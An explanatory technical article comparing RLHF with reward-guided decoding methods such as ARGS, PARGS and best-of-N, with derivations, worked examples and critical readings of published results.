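# Reward-guided decoding as a substitute for RLHF: ARGS, GenARM and reward over-optimisation

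## What does RLHF do, and what could replace its training step?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people rate its answers more highly. Developers ask people which of several answers is better, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then use reinforcement learning to change the language model's weights until its answers score well. Reward-guided decoding, or guided decoding for short, keeps the reward model but skips the reinforcement learning. The language model's weights stay frozen, and the reward model influences the choice of each piece of text as the language model writes. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced ARGS, the best-known early version, in 2024. Later that year, in *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues proposed a reward model built specifically for guided decoding.

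Both methods try to approximate the probability distribution over answers that RLHF training targets. Whether they can replace RLHF depends largely on how closely they approximate it and how much computation they need to do so.

### From text prediction to a reward model

A language model handles text as tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A decoding procedure then picks a token, either at random in proportion to these probabilities or by always taking the likeliest one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is therefore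 a product of next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training on web text teaches a model to continue documents plausibly, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further training. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it adds George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

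Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first remedy. People write good answers to sample prompts, and further training raises the probability of each token in those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, still the standard reference for the RLHF recipe: a team of about 40 contractors, and a fine-tuning set of roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The model that comes out of this stage is the base model, the one that RLHF goes on to train and that guided decoding leaves alone. (Many authors call it the reference model, and keep "base" for a model with no fine-tuning at all.)

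A demonstration shows one acceptable wording but not which other wordings would have been worse, and good demonstrations are expensive to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to produce an expert one. RLHF therefore uses preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this part of the dataset produced many times that number of pairs.

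The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit a reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise the average of

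−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the preferred answer of each pair and y_l the rejected one. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. The result is a whole-answer reward model, which takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns one score. Since only differences enter the loss, adding the same amount to every answer for a given prompt changes nothing, and a score means something only next to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

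In cross-validation, the reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted the preferences of labellers in the training group 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another about as often, 72.6% of the time. The models still mispredicted more than a quarter of preferences, so it helps to distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score the reward model gives, from the true reward, which is the quality that score is supposed to represent.

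### The objective and its optimum

Training the language model only for the highest average score would make it stop producing varied text, even with a flawless reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best strategy would be to put all probability on the single top-scoring answer. A real reward model may also give inaccurate scores. It learns from answers that the base model tends to write, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that its accuracy is in doubt on answers very different from these.

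RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. Writing π₀ for the base model and π for the model under training, the objective for a prompt x is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over answers drawn from π. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

a sum over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The number λ sets how heavily the reward counts. At small λ the penalty is steep and the model barely moves, while at large λ reward is nearly all that matters. Notation varies between papers, and it is easy to trip over: Rafailov and colleagues and Xu and colleagues write β for what is here 1/λ, whereas Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise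 Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write β for λ itself.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over answers from π, so they combine into one:

E[ r(x, y) − (1/λ) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] = (1/λ) · E[ log( π₀(y | x) · e^(λ r(x, y)) ) − log π(y | x) ]

The product inside the first logarithm is positive for every answer that the base model can write, but the products do not add up to one. Dividing by their total, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) · e^(λ r(x, y)), makes a proper probability distribution out of them:

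π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Substituting this back in, the objective becomes

(1/λ) · [ log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_λ) ]

Z(x) does not depend on π, so training does not affect it. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the only optimum. This tilted distribution is the base model's distribution over answers, with each answer reweighted by the exponential of λ times its reward.

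For example, a prompt might have only three possible answers, A, B and C, with base-model probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the least likely answer scores highest. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from base (nats) |
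|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tilted, λ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Tilted, λ = 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At λ = 1 the most likely answer is B, although C has a higher reward, because the base model's low probability for C still counts. Doubling λ raises C's probability to two thirds. Always answering C gives the highest reward, but at λ = 1 its value under the objective is 2.00 − 2.30 = −0.30, below the unchanged base model's 0.50. At any λ, tilting only reweights answers the base model can already produce, so an answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero.

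### Training towards the tilted distribution

Classical RLHF approximates the tilted distribution with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model under training starts as a copy of the base model. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty and adjusts the weights so that answers with better-than-expected results become more probable. A clipping rule limits the size of each update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in typical implementations, the model receives the reward once, at the end of the answer, and the penalty at each token. PPO usually trains a fourth network, the value function, to estimate the expected result. Developers also have to choose the strength of the penalty, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they often adjust it during training to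 hold the divergence near a set value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls PPO one approximate optimiser for the objective and lists many parts of it that can go wrong. Even so, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained this way, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

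Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of both the reinforcement learning and the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the tilted distribution and solves it for the reward: r(x, y) = (1/λ) · log( π_λ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + (1/λ) · log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a loss in which the language model's own probabilities play the part of the reward:

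−log σ( (1/λ) · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) ] )

Training on preference pairs with this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs the model currently orders wrongly. DPO doesn't sample from the model during training. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Those experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO still changes the language model's weights, so each new model or set of preferences needs its own training run.

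PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but in practice each only approximates it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) treats the claim that a trained model equals the tilted distribution as a simplifying assumption, which seems right. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one component of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the dominant method for handling human preferences. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also finds that recent large-scale training recipes make heavy use of KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

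### Sampling instead of training

The formula for the tilted distribution contains the base model, the reward model and λ, but no RLHF-trained model. Training is one way to get answers that follow this distribution. The alternative is to leave the base model unchanged and try to sample such answers from it directly.

Korbak and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, the reward as evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Statisticians have two broad ways to approximate a posterior they cannot compute exactly. Variational inference fits a model's parameters until the model resembles the posterior, and RLHF is a case of it. Sampling methods draw from the posterior without building a model of it, and they include guided decoding, which steers a language model while it writes. Both approaches can fail because the reward model scores answers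 badly, which makes the target wrong, or because they approximate the target poorly. Guided decoding is as exposed to the first problem as RLHF, since it relies on the same kind of reward model, but its approximation errors are different.

Some approximation is unavoidable. Computing Z(x) means adding up a term for every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. We can avoid computing Z(x) by drawing answers from the base model and randomly discarding some, with lower-scoring answers discarded more often. This gives exact samples if the highest possible score is known. In the example above, with λ = 2, it takes between six and seven drafts per accepted answer. But as λ rises, the number of drafts approaches one divided by the base model's probability of the best answer, and that probability is tiny for real text.

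Writing the answer token by token requires the same sum in another form. Suppose that answers A and B open with "Yes" and answer C with "No". The base model opens with "Yes" 90% of the time. Under the tilted distribution at λ = 2, the figure should be 34%, but calculating it requires the scores of the complete answers. The correct probability of a next token is proportional to its base probability times the average of e^(λ r(x, y)) over all the ways the base model might finish the answer after that token. Rashid and colleagues show that these sums grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

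The simplest workaround is best-of-N, which samples N complete answers from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no training beyond the reward model and no access to the base model's probabilities. In the three-answer example, best-of-10 returns A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.01, 0.34 and 0.65, not far from the tilted distribution at λ = 2. The match is imperfect, since best-of-10 is 1.24 nats from the base model, while a tilted distribution with the same average reward would be 1.18 nats away. A softer variant picks among the N answers at random, with weights e^(λ r(x, y)), and comes closer to the tilted distribution as N grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses such a reweighting, over 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, as an idealised stand-in for RLHF training. Sampling that many answers is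 feasible in an experiment but not in a product. Rafailov and colleagues call best-of-N computationally impractical even for moderate N, because every query requires generating N full answers. In their dialogue experiments, the gains levelled off at around N = 128.

Guided decoding intervenes earlier, at each token. The base model proposes probabilities for the next token, a reward signal scores the candidates, and the procedure chooses according to

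log π₀(next token | x, text so far) + λ · (reward for that token)

This has the same form as the logarithm of the tilted distribution, applied to one token instead of a whole answer. The normaliser sums over a single vocabulary, or a shortlist of candidates, and takes little compute. The model writes one answer instead of N. The procedure lacks the exact average over all possible endings and uses the token's reward as a substitute. ARGS gets that reward by applying a whole-answer reward model to the unfinished text, while GenARM trains an autoregressive reward model that scores every possible next token.

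*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the sampling approach to agents built on commercial models whose weights and full token probabilities are unavailable. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small learned model to estimate how well each is likely to end, and periodically drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. With enough attempts, the surviving runs approximate the tilted distribution. In three simulated environments (online shopping, science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting), it beat prompting. With more computing time per task, it also outperformed models trained with GRPO, a successor to PPO that requires access to the weights.

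Guided decoding still relies on human preferences. It needs a competent base model, a set of preference pairs and a reward model trained on them. Xu and colleagues train GenARM's reward model on the same kind of data, with essentially the same loss, as an ordinary whole-answer reward model. Guided decoding then steers the base model without further training it. The reward model can be much smaller than the base model. In the dialogue experiments of Rashid and colleagues, it was about 20 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that wrote the answers. The same reward model can also steer other base models, whereas a PPO or DPO run improves only the model it was applied to. However, the reward model has to run alongside the base model for every answer.

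## How does ARGS steer a model while it writes?

ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, takes the kind of whole-answer reward model that developers train for RLHF and runs it before every token. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, start from a frozen base model, a reward model, a shortlist size k and a guidance strength λ, which they write as w. Each pass through the loop adds one token to the answer:

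1. Run the base model on the prompt and the text so far, and keep the k likeliest next tokens.
2. Append each of these candidates to the text, which gives k unfinished answers that differ only in their last token.
3. Score each unfinished answer with the reward model.
4. Multiply each reward by λ and add it to the base model's own score for that candidate.
5. Choose a candidate by its total, keep it, and start again until the answer reaches the desired length.

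For a candidate token v, the total is

s(v) = logit(v) + λ · r(x, text so far + v)

ARGS-greedy takes the candidate with the highest total. ARGS-stochastic samples a candidate with probability proportional to e^(s(v)/τ). A higher temperature τ makes the choice more random, and as τ approaches zero, ARGS-stochastic becomes ARGS-greedy. Setting λ to zero restores ordinary decoding.

Khanov and colleagues describe the base model's score only as its output for the token, which could mean a probability or a logit. *SyRuP* (2026), which uses ARGS as a baseline, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) both treat it as the logit. Log-probabilities would lead to the same choices, because they differ from the logits by the same constant for every candidate. Raw probabilities would lead to different choices. They all lie between 0 and 1, so at any λ above 1, a one-point difference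 in reward would outweigh any difference in probability.

The shortlist keeps the amount of computation manageable. Without it, the reward model would have to score one unfinished answer for every token in the vocabulary at every step. With k = 10 and a 128-token answer, it scores 1,280 unfinished answers in total. The shortlist also limits how much the reward can change the text, since a token outside the base model's top k can't be chosen, however high its reward. The base and reward models can differ in size and architecture, but they need to divide text into the same tokens, as *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) points out.

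### A worked example

Suppose k = 3 and the candidates have logits of −0.5, −1.2 and −1.6. The reward model scores the three extended texts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. The table shows the totals at four guidance strengths and the probabilities ARGS-stochastic would assign at τ = 0.7, the temperature Khanov and colleagues use.

| λ | Total, token 1 | Total, token 2 | Total, token 3 | Greedy choice | Sampling probabilities |
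|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −1.60 | Token 1 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.13 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −1.00 | Tie | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| 1.5 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.70 | Token 2 | 0.32, 0.53, 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.20 | Token 2 | 0.10, 0.77, 0.12 |

Token 1's logit is 0.7 higher than token 2's, which makes it about twice as likely under the base model. Token 2's reward is 0.7 higher than token 1's. The two differences cancel at λ = 1, and above that greedy decoding picks token 2. Token 3's combined score passes token 1's once λ exceeds 2.75, but it can never pass token 2's, because token 2 has both a higher logit and a higher reward.

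At temperature τ = 1, ARGS-stochastic multiplies each candidate's base probability by e^(λ × reward), which approximates the tilted distribution token by token. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 moves it further from the tilted distribution, because this sharpens the base model's preferences and raises the effective guidance strength from 1.5 to about 2.1. ARGS-greedy doesn't sample, so it returns one answer per prompt, while the tilted distribution spreads its probability over many.

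### The test on HH-RLHF

For their main experiment, Khanov and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, and HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. Each example has a conversation and two possible replies, one of which crowd workers had marked as more helpful and harmless. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies to get the base model, then trained a copy of the base model on the pairs to get the reward model. On validation data, the reward model picked the preferred reply 74.58% of the time.

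The ARGS paper reports three measures for replies of up to 128 tokens to the test prompts, generated with k = 10 and λ = 1.5. Average reward is the mean score from the reward model. Diversity measures how little a reply repeats itself. It is the share of two-token sequences that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three-token and four-token sequences. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations (embeddings) of the prompt and the reply, computed by a separate model. This measure is rough, since a reply that merely repeated the prompt would presumably score well.

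The comparison covers four ordinary decoding methods: greedy decoding, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and contrastive search. Top-k sampling chooses at random from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling chooses from the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. Contrastive search penalises tokens that resemble the text already written.

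| Decoding method | Average reward | Coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS-greedy | 6.872 | 0.526 | 0.670 |
| ARGS-stochastic | 6.558 | 0.525 | 0.772 |
| Greedy | 5.732 | 0.544 | 0.619 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.476 | 0.551 | 0.783 |
| Contrastive search | 5.245 | 0.470 | 0.824 |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.117 | 0.542 | 0.813 |

ARGS-greedy scored 1.14 points higher than greedy decoding, which works out to a gain of 19.9%, although the abstract reports 19.56%. Neither percentage means much, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. A 1.14-point lead corresponds to a 76% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply.

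Diversity rose from 0.619 to 0.670 and coherence fell from 0.544 to 0.526. The stochastic version's reward was about 0.3 points lower, but its diversity was 0.772, close to that of top-k sampling. Lengthening the shortlist from 10 to 40 candidates made little difference. Increasing λ raised the reward up to a point and then lowered it.

ARGS-greedy raised the average reward of the original LLaMA-7B, which had not been fine-tuned on preferred replies, from 3.981 to 5.026. This did not make up for the missing fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned model scored higher with plain greedy decoding.

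Some of the sample replies show how the text changed as scores rose. When a user asks how to set up a Christmas light show, the greedy reply asks three times how many strings of lights the user wants to connect. The ARGS reply suggests LEDs, power strips, timers and a test run. When another user asks about winter gloves, the greedy reply only asks what the user means by a winter glove. ARGS recommends leather, then praises the gloves as warm, comfortable, soft, strong and versatile in a long run of sentences beginning "They are also". This reply offers more information than the greedy one, but I doubt many people would enjoy reading it.

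### The reward model marks its own work

The average reward in these results comes from the same reward model that guided the decoding. Khanov and colleagues also chose k and λ to maximise average reward on validation data. A higher score therefore shows that picking tokens by reward leads to finished replies with higher rewards, but not that the replies are better. If the reward model had learned to favour long or confident replies regardless of content, ARGS would produce more of them and the average would still rise.

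This also means that the average reward is not enough to detect over-optimisation, when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Detecting it requires a second measure of quality that is not used to choose the tokens.

In one of the smaller experiments, Khanov and colleagues used OPT models, an older open family from Meta, and a dataset of human preferences from Stanford. They guided base models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters with reward models of either 125 or 350 million parameters, and scored all the replies with the larger reward model. ARGS still beat greedy decoding when the smaller reward model guided and the larger one scored, which is a slightly more independent test than using the same model for both. However, both reward models were trained on the same data and could easily share the same mistakes.

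A comparison by GPT-4 is the better check. The researchers sampled 300 HH-RLHF test prompts and showed GPT-4 pairs of replies in random order, to be rated from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. GPT-4 rated ARGS-greedy at least as highly as greedy decoding on 64.33% of prompts. The figure was 62.00% against contrastive search, 55.33% against nucleus sampling and 54.33% against top-k sampling.

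These percentages count ties in favour of ARGS, so it can score above 50% while losing more often than it wins. Top-k sampling won outright on 137 of the 300 prompts. If more than 26 of the remaining 163 were ties, top-k sampling won more often than ARGS. The result against greedy decoding is more secure, since ARGS would have lost more often than it won only if there were more than 86 ties. With 300 prompts, each percentage also has a margin of error of five to six points.

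GPT-4 and the reward model seem to disagree about the ordinary methods, too. By average reward, greedy decoding was the best of the four. In GPT-4's comparisons it did worst against ARGS, and the two sampling methods did best. So the headline result sets ARGS against the baseline that GPT-4 liked least, and its lead over ordinary sampling may be small or nonexistent. All of these comparisons used λ = 1.5. They suggest that this much guidance helped compared with greedy decoding, but they can't show whether less would have been better. (The paper also compares ARGS with PPO and DPO, on the OPT models.)

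### Later tests with other judges

Two later papers tested ARGS-greedy on HH-RLHF with newer base models. Both propose rival methods and use ARGS as a baseline, so there was little reason to tune it carefully. The base models were also Meta's Instruct versions of Llama 3, which had already been through post-training, so there was less for guidance to improve.

Xie and colleagues again used GPT-4 as the judge. They set the unguided model at 50% and reported a win-or-tie rate of 56.33% for ARGS with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 52.67% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Best-of-16 reached 69.00% and 67.33%.

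Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each reply separately. They used different reward models for the two base models.

| Base model | Unguided | ARGS-greedy | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.66 | 8.09 | 8.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.67 |

ARGS nearly matched best-of-64 with the 3-billion-parameter model, but achieved only about a seventh of best-of-64's improvement with the 8-billion-parameter model. Lin and Zhang also ran multiple-choice tests, where the answers can be checked. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, ARGS raised the larger model's accuracy from 44.1% to 51.4% but lowered the smaller model's from 39.5% to 37.3%.

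In both papers, independent judges found that ARGS improved dialogue replies, but the gains were modest. For the larger models, the gains were much smaller than those from best-of-N with the same reward model.

### Earlier guided decoding

Researchers were steering text token by token well before ARGS, usually towards a single attribute such as a topic or a polite tone. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, derived their method from Bayes' rule:

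P(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text so far + next token) · P(next token | text so far)

The language model supplies the last factor. A small classifier supplies the other by estimating, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have the attribute. To train it, Yang and Klein cut example texts off at every possible point and labelled each fragment by whether the complete text had the attribute. FUDGE then multiplies the two probabilities for each of the 200 most likely next tokens. Taking the logarithm of this product gives the ARGS rule with λ = 1 and the log of the classifier's probability as the reward.

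Training on fragments lets the classifier look ahead. In one test, GPT-2 had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet after a first line by Shakespeare. One first line ended in "fear", and FUDGE finished with "That's pretty clear", where "pretty" supplies the syllables needed to put the rhyme in the right place. Its lines met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, against 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for GPT-2 alone. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic checker only 45% of the time, which is more a sign of the checker's limits than of FUDGE's skill.

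*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) is closer still to ARGS. It adds a weighted reward to the logits of the k most likely tokens and samples from the result, as ARGS-stochastic does at τ = 1. Deng and Raffel used it to make text less toxic and to control whether it sounded positive or negative. Khanov and colleagues describe the work as concurrent with their own.

ARGS changed the source of the reward. Deng and Raffel trained their reward model on texts with numerical labels for a given attribute, using a loss that covered its prediction at every point in the text. Khanov and colleagues trained theirs on pairwise human preferences with the standard RLHF loss, which made guided decoding a possible substitute for RLHF and let developers reuse reward models they already had. But such a model is trained only on complete replies, whereas FUDGE's classifier and Deng and Raffel's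 reward model were trained on unfinished text.

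## Can a reward model trained on whole answers judge unfinished ones?

At each step, guided decoding must predict how good the reply will be once the base model has completed it. A reward model trained only on finished replies may not provide that prediction. The tilted distribution determines exactly what the prediction should be, so ARGS and the methods that try to improve on it can all be compared against the same target.

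### The exact next-token correction

Let h stand for the prompt and the text so far, v for a candidate next token, and r for the reward of the finished answer. The chance that an answer from the tilted distribution begins with h is the sum of the tilted probabilities of all answers with that beginning:

P_λ(h) = π₀(h) · E[e^(λr) | h] / Z

Here E[… | h] is the average over all the ways the base model might finish h, each counted in proportion to its probability. The chance of v coming next is P_λ(h + v) divided by P_λ(h), and Z cancels:

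π_λ(v | h) = π₀(v | h) · E[e^(λr) | h + v] / E[e^(λr) | h]

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so only the numerator affects the choice. Taking logarithms gives a rule with the same form as the one in ARGS:

log π₀(v | h) + λ · V_λ(h + v), where V_λ(h + v) = (1/λ) · log E[e^(λr) | h + v]

V_λ is the exact correction, in the same units as the reward. With a temperature of 1 and no shortlist, ARGS-stochastic would sample exactly from the tilted distribution if the reward model scored every unfinished text at V_λ. The reward model only needs to get the differences in V_λ between candidates right.

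Suppose the base model gives tokens A and B equal probability. After A, the finished answer gets a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, while after B it always gets 1. At λ = 1, the average of e^(λr) is (1 + 7.39) / 2 = 4.19 for A and 2.72 for B, so A's probability should be 4.19 / 6.91, or about 61%.

| λ | Exact correction for A | Exact correction for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 53% |
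| 1 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 79% |
| 4 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 96% |

Both tokens lead to an average reward of 1, but A should get the higher probability because guidance continues after this step and can still push towards the ending worth 2. At λ = 1, it would reach that ending 88% of the time. After B, guidance can't raise the reward any further. The exact correction is therefore larger than the plain average reward whenever the outcome is uncertain. The gap widens as λ grows, so the plain average is a good substitute when λ is low.

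### What the training loss leaves open

The Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers has no term for the score of an incomplete one. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can therefore minimise this loss and still assign any value to an incomplete answer.

The proof treats the score of a text as the sum of its tokens' contributions. Preference data determine the total for a complete answer but not how that total is divided among the tokens. For example, a three-token answer that scores 2 could have contributions of 2, 0 and 0, or 0, 0 and 2, or 5, −4 and 1. All three fit the training data equally well, but they give the first token alone scores of 2, 0 and 5 respectively.

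In the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe, every unfinished answer scores zero and the whole reward arrives with the last token. ARGS would then add zero to every candidate's score until the last step, so in a 128-token reply the reward model would influence only the final token. This failure is fairly harmless, because the reply is no worse than an unguided one. But the theorem also permits contributions like 5, −4 and 1, where a high early score is unrelated to the quality of the finished answer. Guidance would then push the text strongly in a random direction.

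### How real reward models score fragments

The theorem describes everything the loss permits, a much wider range than training tends to produce. It allows each text's score to vary independently of the others. But a neural network computes every score with the same weights, so a fragment will usually score somewhat like the finished texts it resembles. Finished answers also vary in length, and the first two sentences of a long answer often look like a complete short one.

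The ARGS results show that scores for unfinished answers carry some information about the final score, at least for the reward models tested. Guidance raised the average reward of finished HH-RLHF replies, which it could hardly have done by influencing only the last token. In Rashid and colleagues' tests on summarising Reddit posts, ARGS reached an average reward of 1.57, against −0.11 for top-k sampling.

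Scores for unfinished answers are also noisy. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence through an answer about estimating variance. The score fell by 6.13 points at the sentence "To estimate the variance of a variable, you can use the following formula:" and rose by only 0.56 when the formula appeared. It then rose by 4.12 points as the answer began to explain the symbols. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the answer introduced the formula too abruptly. It seems at least as likely that the reward model scored the text as if it ended at the colon, which would make it a bad answer even if the finished one was excellent.

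Rashid and colleagues compared a reward model's scores with human judgement on 40 pairs of summaries, split into four equal groups. They cut the summaries in three groups to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length and left the fourth group whole. Two people marked which summary in each pair looked more promising. With ties excluded, the reward model, which was trained on whole answers, agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs. On the shortened pairs, agreement was 50%, 43% and 50%, from shortest to longest, which is no better than the 50% expected by chance.

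We would expect this pattern from the theorem, but with only ten pairs at each length, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. It's also unclear how well people can judge a quarter of a summary, so some of the disagreement may be due to their errors.

### Training on unfinished answers

The most direct remedy is to put fragments into the training data. Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in a preference pair to the same number of tokens, i, and assume that the opening of the preferred answer is the preferred opening. The loss becomes

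−log σ( r(x, first i tokens of y_w) − r(x, first i tokens of y_l) )

for a range of values of i. They call the resulting method PARGS. At each step it works like ARGS-stochastic, with the prefix-trained reward model in place of the ordinary one.

Many individual inherited labels are wrong, because an answer can start badly and still win, or start well and lose. With enough data, though, these errors average out. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ(r(fragment 1) − r(fragment 2)) equals the probability that an answer beginning with fragment 1 beats one beginning with fragment 2. A fragment's score then reflects how likely answers that begin with it are to win, which is what guided decoding needs.

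These prospects still differ from the exact correction. In the example with tokens A and B, half of the answers that begin with A score one point less than B's answer and win 27% of the time, while the other half score one point more and win 73% of the time. A therefore wins half its comparisons overall, and even a perfect prefix-trained reward model would give A and B the same score. Each would get a probability of 50%, instead of 61% for A and 39% for B. This also assumes that the answers in the preference data continue as the base model would continue them, but they often come from other models.

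A second theorem locates the discrepancy. For any length i, there is a tilted distribution over texts of exactly i tokens:

T_i(text) ∝ π₀(text) · e^(λ r(text))

Each T_i is the optimum of its own RLHF problem, in which the reward model judges texts at that length. Rashid and colleagues show that PARGS chooses token v with probability proportional to

T_i(h + v) / T_(i−1)(h)

where h + v contains i answer tokens. An ordinary conditional probability has the same form, but its numerator and denominator come from a single distribution. Here they come from two. The two would fit together only if e^(λ r(h)) were proportional to the average of e^(λ r(h + v)) over the base model's next tokens, and nothing in the training enforces this. In the example, the average is 4.19 after A and 2.72 after B, although A and B have equal scores. The finished text therefore doesn't follow the tilted distribution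 for any one reward.

Rashid and colleagues argue that this trade-off is necessary because the exact calculation is intractable, and that no answer length is a better basis than any other for defining the right policy. The first argument is convincing, but the second is less so because people read and rate complete answers, and RLHF aims at the distribution over those.

The remedy takes little compute. Rashid and colleagues started from an existing reward model and trained it for one more pass on a random selection of fragments. For the Reddit summaries, the average reward was 1.64 with a selection as large as the original dataset and 2.32 with one 1.5 times as large as the dataset. Increasing the selection to two or three times the size of the dataset made no clear difference. Training took about an hour on four graphics cards for each multiple of the dataset.

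### Simulating the rest of the answer

For each candidate token, the base model can write out the rest of the answer, so that the reward model scores only finished text, the kind it was trained on. Averaging e^(λr) over enough completions approximates the exact correction to any desired accuracy.

The estimate is inaccurate with few completions. In the example, a single completion of A earns either 0 or 2, so A's probability is either 27% or 73%. Over many repetitions this averages 50%, not 61%, because the calculation cannot account for the chance of a better ending. With ten completions per token, the average is about 60%.

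The main obstacle is the number of tokens. With ten candidates per step and a maximum of 128 tokens per answer, completing every candidate once takes about 81,000 tokens, enough for 635 full answers. Best-of-635 would use the same number of tokens, and its reward model would also score only finished answers.

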